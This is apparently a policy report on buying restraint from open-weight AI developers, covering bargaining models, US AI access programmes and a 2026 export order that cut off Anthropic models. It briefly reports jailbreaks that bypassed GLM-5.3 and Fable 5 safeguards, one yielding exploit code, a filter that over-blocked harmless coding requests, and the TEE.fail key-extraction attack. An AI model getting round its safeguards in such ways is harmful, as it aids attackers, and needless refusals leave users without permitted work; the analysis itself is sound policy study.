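Suppose again that delay is worth 100 units a month for up to a year, and that four laboratories would each release an equal model after six months on average. The table shows what the payers get as more laboratories agree to withhold their models.

| Laboratories that agree | Expected delay | Value of the delay | Added by the latest to agree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
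| None | 1.5 months | 150 | |
| One | 2.0 months | 200 | 50 |
| Two | 2.9 months | 295 | 95 |
| Three | 5.2 months | 519 | 224 |
| Four | 12 months | 1,200 | 681 |

The four agreements are worth 1,050 to the payers, because they would have got 150 units of delay without paying. If each laboratory has a release gain, G, of 100, the surplus to divide is 650. But once three have signed for 100 each, the payers would give the fourth up to 681, so it can hold out for 581 more than its G, which is most of the surplus. Every laboratory would like to be the fourth, so none has much reason to sign early. The payers can't give all four 681, because that would cost 2,724, more than the agreements are worth to them.

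The payers could instead offer each laboratory 200 on condition that all four accept. A laboratory that refused would then lose its own profit of 100. This works only if the laboratories believe the payers won't make a better offer to whoever refuses, and payers who fear a release will be tempted to make one. If the Chinese government can bind all four, no single laboratory can hold out, but the payers then face one seller who can bargain for the whole surplus. Any payment may also attract new claimants.

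The payers have reasons to hold back too. Suppose five states each value the full deal at 210, and the bill is 800. If all five share it, each pays 160 and gains 50. If one drops out, the other four can still pay 200 each and gain 10, while the state that left gains 210 without paying. If a second state also drops out, the remaining three would have to pay 267 each, more than the deal is worth to them, and it collapses. Each state would like to be the only one to drop out, and a laboratory may publish its weights while they argue.

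A state with enough at stake might pay the full price itself, and so might a company that sells closed models. But the company's offer would be poor evidence of what restraint is worth to the public. As *Who Does Withholding Delay?* points out, controlled access protects such a company's subscription revenue whether or not it makes anyone safer.

### Whether restraint is worth buying

The examples so far are based on the assumption that a month of restraint does more good than harm. If it does more harm than good, a longer delay increases the net harm.

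*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists many of the benefits of open weights. They allow safety research and private use of sensitive data, let outsiders check a developer's claims, and let small companies compete without paying to train a model from scratch. The framework is the joint work of Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.ai, which has a commercial interest in openness.

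In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) is more concerned with countries that cannot train their own models. Gomes cites a finding that only 39 countries host public cloud data centres, and only 30 of those offer the chips needed for AI. If these countries lose open models, Gomes argues, they will depend more on foreign providers, and some users will turn to unsupervised channels. Gomes would rather build safeguards into the chips.

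Much of this benefit comes from small models, which a deal about frontier weights need not touch. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) cites speech models for te reo Māori and a program that diagnoses diseased cassava leaves on a farmer's phone. By contrast, Kimi K3's developer recommends running it on at least 64 specialised chips. However, developers also use their largest models to make better small ones, as DeepSeek did with the six smaller models it published alongside R1. Withholding the largest models could therefore eventually make the small ones worse.

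The economic loss is hard to estimate. *Beyond the Binary* found few studies of open-weight models and relied instead on research about open-source software, including an estimate that such software adds about 2.2 per cent to national incomes in the long run. Much of any loss would fall on people outside the paying countries. Washington might therefore find W positive even if restraint did more harm than good for the world as a whole.

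People disagree at least as much about the harm avoided. In early autumn Nathan Lambert argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights of Claude Mythos in April. GLM-5.3 had since reached a similar level, and more than a month after its release there was little public evidence of serious damage. A run of critical vulnerability disclosures followed in October. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by the argument but is "nervous about it" and no longer sure that "fine" is the right word. The lack of visible damage after GLM-5.3's release is also weak evidence about April, because defenders had spent the months in between using Mythos to look for vulnerabilities. If that work explains why so little happened, the delay was worth a lot.

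Those who favour restraint for the most dangerous capabilities can accept nearly all the listed benefits. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports an exchange between Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, and Papadatos of the safety organisation SaferAI. Delangue says systems that stop one attack can go on to stop millions more. Papadatos considers this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Tse and colleagues also want developers to set stricter limits on dangerous capabilities for open models than for closed ones, which is notable given Z.ai's part in the framework. When Fasano and colleagues tested GLM-5.3, simple techniques got past its safeguards 64 to 100 per cent of the time.

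*A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), by Thinking Machines, an American company that publishes weights, calls safe open models public goods and accepts that release is irreversible. The company is researching whether developers can remove dangerous capabilities from a model without reducing its general intelligence. If they can, payers could ask a holdout to remove capabilities such as designing pathogens and let it publish the rest. That would preserve most of the benefits of openness, and the holdout would ask for much less money because it would keep most of what it gains from release.

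## What do today's access programmes offer, and what do they ask?

Three American programmes already offer foreign governments access to advanced AI, so they give some idea of what an offer to a holdout might look like. OpenAI for Countries is OpenAI's scheme for supplying governments with data centres and products. The US Commerce Department's American AI Exports Program promotes bundles of American technology abroad. Pax Silica is a State Department partnership on the supply chains that AI depends on. None of the three programmes asks recipients in its founding documents not to release model weights.

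| | OpenAI for Countries | American AI Exports Program | Pax Silica |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who offers | OpenAI, in coordination with the US government | Groups of companies that the Commerce Department has approved | The US State Department |
| What the recipient gets | Local data centres, adapted products, training | The chance to buy a complete package, from chips to applications | A stated intention to give "trusted partners" access |
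| Who pays | Largely the recipient | The buyer, sometimes with help from federal lenders | No payment specified |
| What the recipient promises | To invest in American data centres | To pay, and to obey export controls | To cooperate on supply chains and investment security |
| Stated penalty for breach | None in the announcements | None beyond existing law | None |
| Condition on the recipient's own weights | None in the announcements | None in the call for proposals | None in the declaration |

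### OpenAI for Countries

OpenAI (2025) launched its programme on 7 May 2025 as part of Stargate, its project with Oracle and SoftBank to build AI data centres. It offered to help governments build domestic data centres, where they could keep sensitive data, and to adapt ChatGPT to local languages and public services. OpenAI and local investors would also pay into a national start-up fund. In return, partner countries would invest in expanding Stargate. OpenAI hoped to sign ten countries or regions in the first phase.

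A partner country gets a data centre and the use of a model, but not the weights. In a statement on security, OpenAI says nobody will gain access to its models or internal systems without its direct approval. It also says it will assess the risks before deploying each new model, because some advanced models may be too dangerous for certain locations. A country could therefore pay for a data centre and then find the next model unavailable there. In the same statement, OpenAI says it is working with the American officials who oversee export controls, so the US government has some say in these deals even when it is not a party to them.

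In January 2026 OpenAI added help with education, health, job training, disaster response, cybersecurity and start-ups. The first education partners included Estonia, Greece, Jordan, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). *How countries can end the capability overhang* (Osborne, 2026) explains the change by noting that many people with access to AI make little use of it. Among the more than 70 countries where people use ChatGPT most, some use three times as much of its advanced reasoning per person as others. If that is right, a country that can already buy ChatGPT may gain more from teacher training than from another promise of access. There is no particular reason to doubt the usage figures, which come from OpenAI's own records, though the company has an obvious interest in getting people to use its products more.

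### Stargate UAE

The programme's first deal was with the UAE. On 15 May 2025 the Emirati and American presidents unveiled plans for a five-gigawatt data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. A week later, OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* announced a one-gigawatt cluster there, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026. G42, an Emirati AI company controlled by the country's national security adviser, is building the cluster with several American partners.

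The UAE is paying a great deal for this. The first gigawatt will cost $30 billion, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). In return for Nvidia's chips and other American technology, the UAE also agreed to invest in Stargate's data centres in the United States and to cut its AI ties with China. In November 2026 OpenAI signed further agreements in Abu Dhabi, and Lee (2026), in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*, mentions reports that funds in the region were discussing joining a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion.

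The UAE's benefits are less clear. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) says that the campus's computing power is for large American cloud companies and other approved providers, who will serve customers across the region. The UAE must keep the technology from being diverted and help check who the customers are. OpenAI's announcement adds that the UAE will be the first country to "enable ChatGPT nationwide", but gives neither a price nor a duration. People in the UAE could already use ChatGPT, so this promise is worth little unless it includes a better version or a lower price.

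By early December 2026, about nineteen months after the announcement, G42's data-centre company had finished the two buildings for the first 200 megawatts and was starting to commission them, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. Those 200 megawatts are a fifth of the first cluster and a twenty-fifth of the planned campus. A holdout that accepted a similar offer might have to keep several generations of models private before it received any computing power.

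Hosting the campus has also proved dangerous. Iranian attacks damaged two of Amazon's data centres in the UAE in March 2026, and in April Iran's armed forces issued a video naming Stargate UAE as a possible target. Reuters' sources say officials now expect to spread later phases across the country and are considering putting some facilities underground. G42 says work is going as planned.

Neither announcement says what happens if the UAE breaks its promises. In practice, the United States could refuse to license more chips. A later deal with Qatar has more definite terms. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) says the department will authorise exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips by the end of 2028, a third of them for Qatar's national AI company. ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's name for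 AI.) Qatar must control physical and remote access to the chips and check customers' identities, and Commerce's export-control bureau will monitor compliance.

The press release does not mention the weights of any model the Qatari company might train on its 100,000 chips. A promise not to publish those weights would be simple enough to add, and easier to monitor than the existing conditions.

### The American AI Exports Program

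President Trump created the exports programme in July 2025 with Executive Order 14320. It aims to extend American leadership in AI and to make other countries less dependent on technology from American adversaries, according to *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program*, a summary by the law firm Baker Botts. CyberScoop quotes a further aim, that the world should adopt American "technologies, standards, and governance models". "Governance models" could in principle cover rules on releasing weights, but American law lets companies such as Nvidia and Amazon publish their weights, so a country that copied American law would let its companies publish theirs too.

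The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) sets out the rules. Each group of companies has to offer a "full-stack" package with five layers:

1. chips, servers, cloud services and other infrastructure
2. systems for preparing and labelling data
3. AI models
4. security for those models
5. applications for particular uses, such as health care or farming

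An American company must lead the group, and at least 51 per cent of the hardware's value should normally come from the United States. No member or subcontractor may be from a "country of concern", a legal category that includes China.

The government's help goes to the sellers. If Commerce designates a package, American diplomats can promote it to foreign buyers, officials can prioritise its export licences, and federal lenders may consider financing it. The call for proposals states that designation guarantees neither this support nor any sales. Foreign buyers might get a licence sooner or a cheaper loan, but they still have to pay for the technology.

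Companies had submitted 78 applications by the end of June 2026 (International Trade Administration, *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps*, 2026). Commerce designated the first 33 packages on 16 November and now calls the scheme the American SI Exports Program. From 30 November, companies could also apply for support for single deals without offering all five layers. One designated package, from the business-software company Salesforce, combines its cloud service with AI agents that run on its own and other companies' models. Salesforce says its technology already supported government work in more than 30 countries (Stan, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, 2026).

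This makes it hard to say what the programme adds. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warned in June that it could approve deals that companies would have pursued anyway. A country that can buy the same products without the programme has no reason to promise anything in return. To get a promise, the US government would also have to threaten to block ordinary sales.

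The programme may give some foreign developers a reason to publish their weights. The owner of a model in a package must normally be at least 51 per cent American. An open-weight model can instead be included if a qualifying American company adapts, secures and supports it, as long as the developer is not from a country of concern. A French laboratory with a closed model would therefore usually be ineligible, but if it published the weights, an American company could include the model in a package. The benefit to the laboratory is probably small, since the American company would collect the fees, but it adds to the release gain, G.

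Commerce can make an exception for a foreign developer that it recognises as a "National Champion Enterprise", which may then supply a closed model for a package in its home country. Commerce decides case by case whether this serves the national interest. It could make the exception conditional on the developer not releasing frontier weights.

### Pax Silica

Seven countries signed the Pax Silica Declaration in December 2025, and by August 2026 there were 25 signatories, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026). A separate statement on AI opportunity had 35 signatories, who express support for innovation, fair competition and "trusted collaboration" (Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*).

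The declaration commits its signatories to very little. NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* reprints the full text, in which the signatories "encourage", "seek", "intend" and "endeavor". They will endeavour to give trusted partners access to the "full stack" of AI technology, but the text doesn't specify which models or chips this includes, how much partners will get, or when, and it includes no penalties.

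In a sentence about coordinating the enforcement of "our respective policies", the signatories recognise the importance of protecting "sensitive technologies" from undue access by countries of concern. Publishing a frontier model would certainly give those countries access to it, but the sentence covers open weights only where a signatory has a policy against publishing them.

In November 2026 ten countries, including the United States, the UAE, Qatar, India and the United Kingdom, signed a further San Francisco Declaration. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) describes its purpose as combating the unauthorised transfer or misuse of technology. A developer would not normally need anyone's authorisation to publish its own weights. *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports that the declaration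 sets up five working groups and imposes no immediate trade restrictions. If these governments ever wanted a common rule on open weights, the working groups would be an obvious place to negotiate it.

Bean defends Pax Silica in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, but reports that critics call it non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States. Its declaration calls for "reducing coercive dependencies", but a country that relied on American models, chips and cloud services would be exposed to coercion from Washington instead. A country that mainly contributes money or a market would be more exposed than South Korea or Japan, whose factories supply parts that the American AI industry needs.

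American officials have done little to calm these fears. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) reports that Jacob Helberg, the State Department official in charge of Pax Silica, called the push for home-grown AI infrastructure "backward and counterproductive". In the same article, Saif Khan, a former Commerce Department adviser, predicts that much of the world will lean towards Chinese open-weight models. The article appeared two weeks after the order barring foreigners from Anthropic's best models. Brookings' *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models* points out that the order is hard to reconcile with a plan to export the full range of American AI.

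### Why the programmes do not ask for restraint

The United States is using these programmes to compete with China for customers. The call for proposals says that a package will generally have a stronger case if it could sway a buyer choosing between American technology and technology from a country of concern. A ban on releasing weights would make the American offer less attractive, and Chinese suppliers would be unlikely to ask for anything similar.

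Ruby Scanlon and Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security argue that the programme's packages should include carefully evaluated open-weight models for countries that care most about independence, according to Boston Global Forum's *CNAS Insight* (2026).

The programmes also differ from a payment for restraint in that the recipients pay. OpenAI, Nvidia and the other providers expect to make a profit, so the cost to the provider, C, is negative. They therefore have some room to lower the price in return for a promise about weights, but they would lose revenue and would probably want their government to compensate them.

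The programmes also mostly reach the wrong countries. The exports programme excludes Chinese companies, which make up most of the potential holdouts, and most of OpenAI's education partners could not train a frontier model.

The programmes do obtain a promise of distance from China, but that distance is hard to define when Chinese weights are free to download. In September 2025, four months after the Stargate UAE announcement, G42 and an Abu Dhabi university released K2-Think, which was built on Alibaba's Qwen. They needed no contract with Alibaba, so a country can cut its commercial ties with Chinese AI companies and still build on their work. K2-Think's successor, K2 Think V2, uses a base model from the same university. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) nevertheless wrote in March that the UAE was increasingly working with China on AI.

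### Does access make a state less likely to release its own model?

The UAE kept publishing weights after accepting one of the largest access deals on offer. Another Abu Dhabi institute had been releasing its Falcon models since 2023, and K2-Think and its successor both came out after the deal. So the offer of American technology was not enough by itself to stop the UAE from publishing weights.

This is only weak evidence about what a condition would achieve. Nobody appears to have asked the UAE to keep its weights private, so it broke no promise by publishing them. K2-Think is also a small model, with 32 billion parameters, and is well short of the frontier, so the United States had little reason to use its bargaining power to prevent the release. The UAE might have agreed to give up such releases for little in return.

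Access could still affect whether a state trains a model at all, because access to someone else's model makes having its own less valuable. It changes G very little, because the state has that access whether or not it releases its own model. Suppose a state can train a model for $500 million. The model is worth $400 million for use at home, and releasing it would bring a further $200 million in prestige and new business. The table shows how different offers would change the state's decision.

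| Offer | Value at home | Gain from release | Cost of training | Net gain from building |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | $400m | $200m | $500m | $100m |
| Access to a better closed model | $150m | $200m | $500m | −$150m |
| Access and cheap chips | $150m | $200m | $200m | $150m |
| Access and cheap chips, with a ban on release | $150m | $0 | $200m | −$50m |

With no offer, the state builds a model and releases it. If it gets access to a better closed model, its own would be less useful, so it doesn't build one, even though the payers never asked it to hold back. If the offer also includes cheap chips, building becomes worthwhile again. Deals like those with the UAE and Qatar include both access and chips, so they could easily lead to more open models than access alone would, depending on how many of the chips the state's own developers can use.

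A ban on release would cost this state $150 million. By not building, it would give up the $200 million gain from release but save the cost of training. If the access and chips together were worth more than $150 million to the state, it would be better off accepting the ban than losing the whole offer.

The example depends heavily on the state's own model still being worth $150 million at home once the state has access to a better one. Part of that value comes from adapting the model to local needs, which a provider can partly do. The rest is insurance against losing access. If the state trusted the provider less, and the value at home rose above $300 million, the state would build and release its own model even without the cheap chips.

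## How firm is a promise of access to a closed model?

Access to a closed model is an awkward thing to offer in return for withholding weights, because the provider can switch off access within hours, while a release is permanent. Even if the provider later restores access, the holdout may have spent months withholding a model that was losing its value. A careful holdout would therefore ask for an *access guarantee*, a promise by a firm or state to keep specified closed models available for a specified time. None of the American access programmes has published one, and events in June 2026 showed how much a foreign customer can lose without one.

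### The June 2026 order

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable was for the general public and had filters that blocked most requests related to hacking. Mythos had fewer filters and was available only to selected organisations for defensive security work. Less than two weeks before the order, Anthropic had announced that it was extending Mythos to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries, according to *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy and colleagues, 2026). Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that Anthropic had also offered the European Union access after weeks of negotiation.

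Researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes an official as saying the administration tried to get Anthropic to hold the models back and failed. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before providing either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) says Commerce gave Anthropic 90 minutes.

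Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone that night, though its older models stayed available. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) explains that businesses using Fable through the big cloud platforms lost it too, because the legal duty fell on Anthropic as the supplier, and that customers usually had no remedy under their contracts.

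The order needed very little procedure. Commerce issued it as an "is-informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one company immediately and without public consultation. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, later told a House committee that the letter had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to, according to S&P Global (2026).

A foreign customer's lawyer would probably not have predicted the Commerce Department's order extending export controls to advanced AI models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had published three opinions, the first in 2009, under which remote use of software was not an export. A bill to extend export controls to remote access was still before Congress. One of Anthropic's customers sued, arguing that the order exceeded the department's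 powers.

The two sides never agreed on how dangerous the bypass was, and foreign customers lost access before the question was settled. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, as saying that the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic tested weaker models and found that several could identify the same vulnerabilities and all could write the same exploit.

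### How access came back

On 26 June a second letter allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos to certain "trusted partners". Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that these were more than 100 companies and federal agencies, all based in the United States. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable returned worldwide the next day, but Mythos did not. Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government on access for international partners.

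The government published no conditions for lifting the controls, and Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* reported that it remained unclear what changes had met Commerce's concerns. The fullest account is the company's own. In Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company says it trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases. It also made four commitments:

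- to give government evaluators early access to important new models and their safeguards
- to report serious bypasses and patterns of misuse quickly
- to provide staff and computing power for joint research
- to work towards a voluntary security standard for the industry

This settlement gave foreign customers nothing, not even a right to notice or consultation. It may have made their access less secure, since earlier testing gives Washington more chances to stop a model before it reaches them.

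A government can also delay access to a new model, as happened with OpenAI's GPT-5.6. On 26 June OpenAI announced that, at the government's request, it was releasing its new models first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. The company called this a short-term step, and the government later dropped the restriction. A guarantee against withdrawal would not have helped foreign customers, because they had never had GPT-5.6. They would have needed a promise of access to models that did not exist when they signed.

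Kessler told the House committee that developers now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary process for new releases. So another order is quite possible, though the backlash to this one may discourage officials from using such a blunt measure again.

### How a provider can reduce access without ending it

When Fable returned, it was slightly worse. The new filter flagged harmless coding requests more often, and Anthropic passed blocked requests to an older model. Subscribers could spend up to half their weekly allowance on Fable until 7 July. After that, they had to pay for it with usage credits. None of this would have breached a promise to "keep Fable 5 available". A useful guarantee would have to cover price, quantity and filtering as well.

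A promise of access would also have to allow for providers retiring old models. Better models arrive so quickly that a two-year promise naming one model would mostly cover the time after that model was obsolete. The holdout would therefore want a promise of access to the provider's best model. But the provider may keep its best model for internal use for months, and would be unlikely to let a foreign government decide when it was ready for release.

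Foreign users may also get a weaker version. For a while after 1 July, American organisations had Mythos and most foreign ones had only Fable. Access differed even among allies, and *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that only a few countries, including the United Kingdom, could run evaluations of Mythos at first.

Providers also choose their customers. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies with majority Chinese ownership, wherever they operated. An American offer to give Chinese laboratories access would first require reversing policies like this one. A provider could also run out of money. Woodward and Rogoyski consider the leading laboratories financially fragile because they have borrowed and raised so much more than they earn, although they expect that another company would buy a failing laboratory instead of letting it close.

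### Reactions abroad

European politicians condemned the June order almost at once. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and said others can unplug infrastructure they control, according to Fortune's *Anthropic shutdown sparks global scramble for sovereign AI* (2026). President Macron, who was hosting the G7 summit that week, asked the United States not to keep the best models to itself and warned that American companies could lose value if they switched access off like a light (Newsday, 2026).

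In practice, Macron responded by seeking access on better terms. Bloomberg Government's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026) describes talks between G7 leaders and technology executives about supplying the models through trusted partners. The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* reports that some European researchers wanted massive joint investment in European AI, while others thought Europe could not compete and should secure access through contracts and trade policy. Governments also disagreed about how much to spend, according to Euronews (2026). The order clearly angered allies, but there is less evidence that it changed their budgets.

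Several releases by open-model developers fell in the same fortnight, but the timing alone does not show that they were responses. Graylin and Rosenwasser name three: Z.ai's GLM-5.2, the Rio city government's model and Fugu Ultra, from the Japanese laboratory Sakana. They write that "none of this was coincidence". The evidence is good for Sakana, which advertised its model as offering frontier capability "without the risk of export controls". The American defence contractor Palantir also published a post urging customers to use open-weight models to "control their fate".

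The link between the order and the other two releases is weaker. Both came out within two days of the order, so they must have been nearly finished before Lutnick wrote his letter. The order may have influenced Z.ai's choice of date and its slogan about borderless access, but Z.ai had been publishing weights for years and would very likely have published these anyway. *Project Greenhouse* (2026), an effort to build a fully open search system, cites the suspension as a reason an organisation might want AI that works without an outside provider's cooperation. This uses the order as an argument for openness but does not show that the order caused the project.

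The order made a deal over weights harder in two ways. It gave customers a new reason to prefer models that nobody can withdraw, which raises the release gain, G. It also lowered V, what an offer of access is worth to a holdout.

### What a doubtful promise is worth

Suppose again that G is $3 billion and that access to the best closed models is worth $4 billion to the holdout, this time over a two-year deal. An 18-day interruption would cost the holdout about $100 million of that, too little to change its decision, but a permanent cutoff is more serious.

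Suppose the chance of a permanent cutoff is the same in every month of the deal, and that by the time it happens the holdout's own model is too old to be worth releasing. If cutoffs occur at a rate of x per two years, the chance of one during the deal is 1 − e^(−x), and the share of the promised access that the holdout can expect to receive is:

S = (1 − e^(−x)) / x

The holdout accepts if $4 billion × S is more than $3 billion, so it can tolerate a risk of a cutoff of up to 45 per cent. This limit is much lower if a cutoff would cause the holdout additional losses, and much higher if the holdout would be compensated.

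| What happens when access ends | Highest acceptable chance of a cutoff |
| --- | --- |
| The holdout loses a further $1 billion, because its companies and public services relied on the model | 32% |
| Nothing further | 45% |
| The holdout receives $1 billion in compensation | 71% |

These percentages are high only because the access is worth a third more than G. If the access were worth $3.2 billion, the middle figure would fall to 12 per cent. The calculation also treats every month of access as equally valuable, but a government is most likely to restrict a model during a security scare, when foreign defenders may need it most.

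### Treaties, statutes and contracts

Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that dependent states negotiate assurances like those used for energy and defence supplies. Producer states would publish their criteria for restricting a model, consult allies in advance, exempt them where possible and provide remedies if they did not. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) proposes creating an American agency by statute to review the security of frontier models. The agency might eventually recognise allies' reviews.

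Rules like these would probably have helped in June. Anthropic could have argued before it had to shut Fable down, instead of afterwards, that weaker models did the same things. But Rasser's agency would still have emergency powers, and officials who believe that a model has become a cyber weapon will want to use those powers.

A promise from one administration may not bind the next. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that sorted countries into three tiers, with eighteen close allies in the most favoured one. The Trump administration rescinded it in May, before its main obligations had taken effect. A statute is harder to undo than a rule. A treaty is harder to get than a statute because it needs two-thirds of the Senate, and Congress can still override it in American law by passing a later statute. Trade agreements usually contain a national security exception, and even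 a state that won its case would have been without the model during the dispute.

A contract with the provider can fix prices and require notice of a model's retirement, since the provider controls both, but it cannot oblige the provider to disobey its own government. A serious guarantee would therefore need to be signed by both the company and the state that regulates it.

### Hosting, encryption and escrow

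Running the model in a data centre in the recipient country would help with some problems, such as a damaged undersea cable or worries about where sensitive data goes. It would not have helped on 12 June, because the letter covered foreign persons anywhere in the world. A user in Abu Dhabi would have lost access whether the server was in Abu Dhabi or Virginia.

Local hosting puts the machines within reach of the recipient's police. A government that lost access could seize the data centre and try to keep the model running. This possibility gives the government bargaining power, but it also gives the provider a good reason not to put its best weights there.

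Encryption might reduce this danger. The provider would encrypt the weights, and the hardware would decrypt them only inside a protected area of the chip, after checking that it was running approved software. The recipient could then use the model without being able to copy it. How firm the guarantee is depends on how long the key lasts. If the chips need a new key from the provider every month, the provider can end access by withholding it. If the key stays in the hardware permanently, the recipient's access is secure, but the provider can no longer make the recipient install new filters or stop misuse.

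The protected area may not keep out a determined state either. In October 2025 American researchers published an attack called TEE.fail. They attached a device costing less than $1,000 to a server's memory, extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD processors, and used the keys to undermine Nvidia's protection for AI chips. The attack requires physical access to the machine, and a host government has both that access and years to work on the problem.

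Under an escrow arrangement, a neutral third party would hold a copy of the weights and hand it over if the provider cut off access without good cause. Software companies often make such arrangements for their source code, but frontier models pose several difficulties. An escrow agent in the United States would need a licence to hand the weights to a foreigner, and the provider would need one before depositing them with an agent elsewhere. Somebody would have to decide whether the provider had good cause, which Anthropic and the government could not agree on in June. The provider would also have to deposit each new model, and every deposit would create another copy that could be stolen.

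Escrow has a worse flaw in this bargain, which is that it could lead to a more dangerous release than the one the payers paid to prevent. The recipient can already publish a frontier model and has asked to be paid not to. If the deal broke down, the escrow agent would give the recipient somebody else's model, probably a better one, just as the recipient's promise not to publish lapsed. The payers might limit the damage by putting an older or less capable model in escrow, but it would be worth less to the recipient.

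These technical measures generally make access firmer by taking control away from the provider, which makes theft or misuse easier. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest cheaper insurance without this problem. A state can store the weights of a good open model and keep enough computing capacity to run it, at a cost of tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. If the provider then cuts off access, public services continue with a somewhat worse model.

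Keeping copies of openly released models would reduce the holdout's loss from a cutoff, making an ordinary API offer more attractive. But this depends on other developers continuing to publish good models. If payers got everyone to withhold their weights, the stored models would fall further behind the frontier each year, and the holdouts would want firmer guarantees of access.

### Penalties and mutual dependence

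Paying the holdout if access is withdrawn is simpler than escrow and avoids the risk of theft. The payers could deposit $1 billion with a neutral bank, which would give it to the holdout if access ended early. As the table shows, this would raise the acceptable risk of a cutoff from 45 to 71 per cent. The money would have to come from the government, since a company would be reluctant to insure a customer against decisions by the company's own regulator.

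The $1 billion would compensate the holdout for a cutoff, but a government that feared attacks on its banks or power grid would readily give up that sum. The deal would also need an exception for cutoffs that the holdout caused by misusing the model or letting others steal it. Otherwise a holdout that tired of the deal could provoke a cutoff and collect the money. Deciding who was at fault would require a tribunal that both sides trusted with secret evidence.

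Some countries can punish a cutoff by other means. The Dutch company ASML leads the world in lithography machines for advanced chips, Taiwan's TSMC dominates chip manufacturing, and China refines roughly 90 per cent of the world's rare earths. Winter-Levy and colleagues advise middle powers to find a similar position in the supply chain, so that the United States would hesitate to cut them off.

The June order is a discouraging test of the idea. It applied to Dutch and Taiwanese users like everyone else, and there is no sign that Commerce considered their countries' importance to the chip industry. The threat may have been too large to be useful. If the Netherlands had stopped exporting lithography machines because it lost access to one model for a few weeks, it would have hurt itself and many bystanders, and American labs would not have felt the effects for months. The threat is more credible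 against a long exclusion, when a slow and expensive response might be reasonable.

A threat to retaliate if access were cut off would be most credible from China, which has used its control of rare earths in trade disputes before. But an American government would worry more about theft by China than by the Netherlands, so China is among the states least likely to be offered a guarantee of access, even though it is the best able to enforce one.

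Even close allies may not trust assurances about a technology they depend on. Woodward and Rogoyski compare AI to satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe, Russia and China each built or revived their own systems, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. Europe built Galileo despite decades of alliance with the United States.

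### The nuclear fuel bank in Kazakhstan

Nuclear diplomats have dealt with a similar problem. A country with nuclear power stations needs enriched uranium, and if it fears foreign suppliers will cut it off, it has a reason to build its own enrichment plant, which could also make material for bombs. In 2010 the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) therefore approved a reserve of low-enriched uranium that no single supplier state would control.

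The reserve opened in 2017 at a metallurgical plant in Ust-Kamenogorsk, in eastern Kazakhstan, and received its uranium in late 2019, nine years after the board's decision. It holds up to 90 tonnes, about enough for one full load of fuel for a large reactor. Setting it up and running it for twenty years costs about $150 million, all from voluntary contributions. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American charity, gave $50 million with backing from Warren Buffett, and the other donors included the United States, the European Union, the UAE, Kuwait and Norway.

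The guarantee is narrow. A country can buy from the bank only if exceptional circumstances have interrupted its supply and it cannot get uranium from the market or another state. It must have a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA and a clean record under it, and it pays the market price. The bank does not make the uranium into fuel rods, so the country still needs a manufacturer willing to do that. Kazakhstan is also landlocked, so the IAEA had to negotiate transit agreements with its neighbours.

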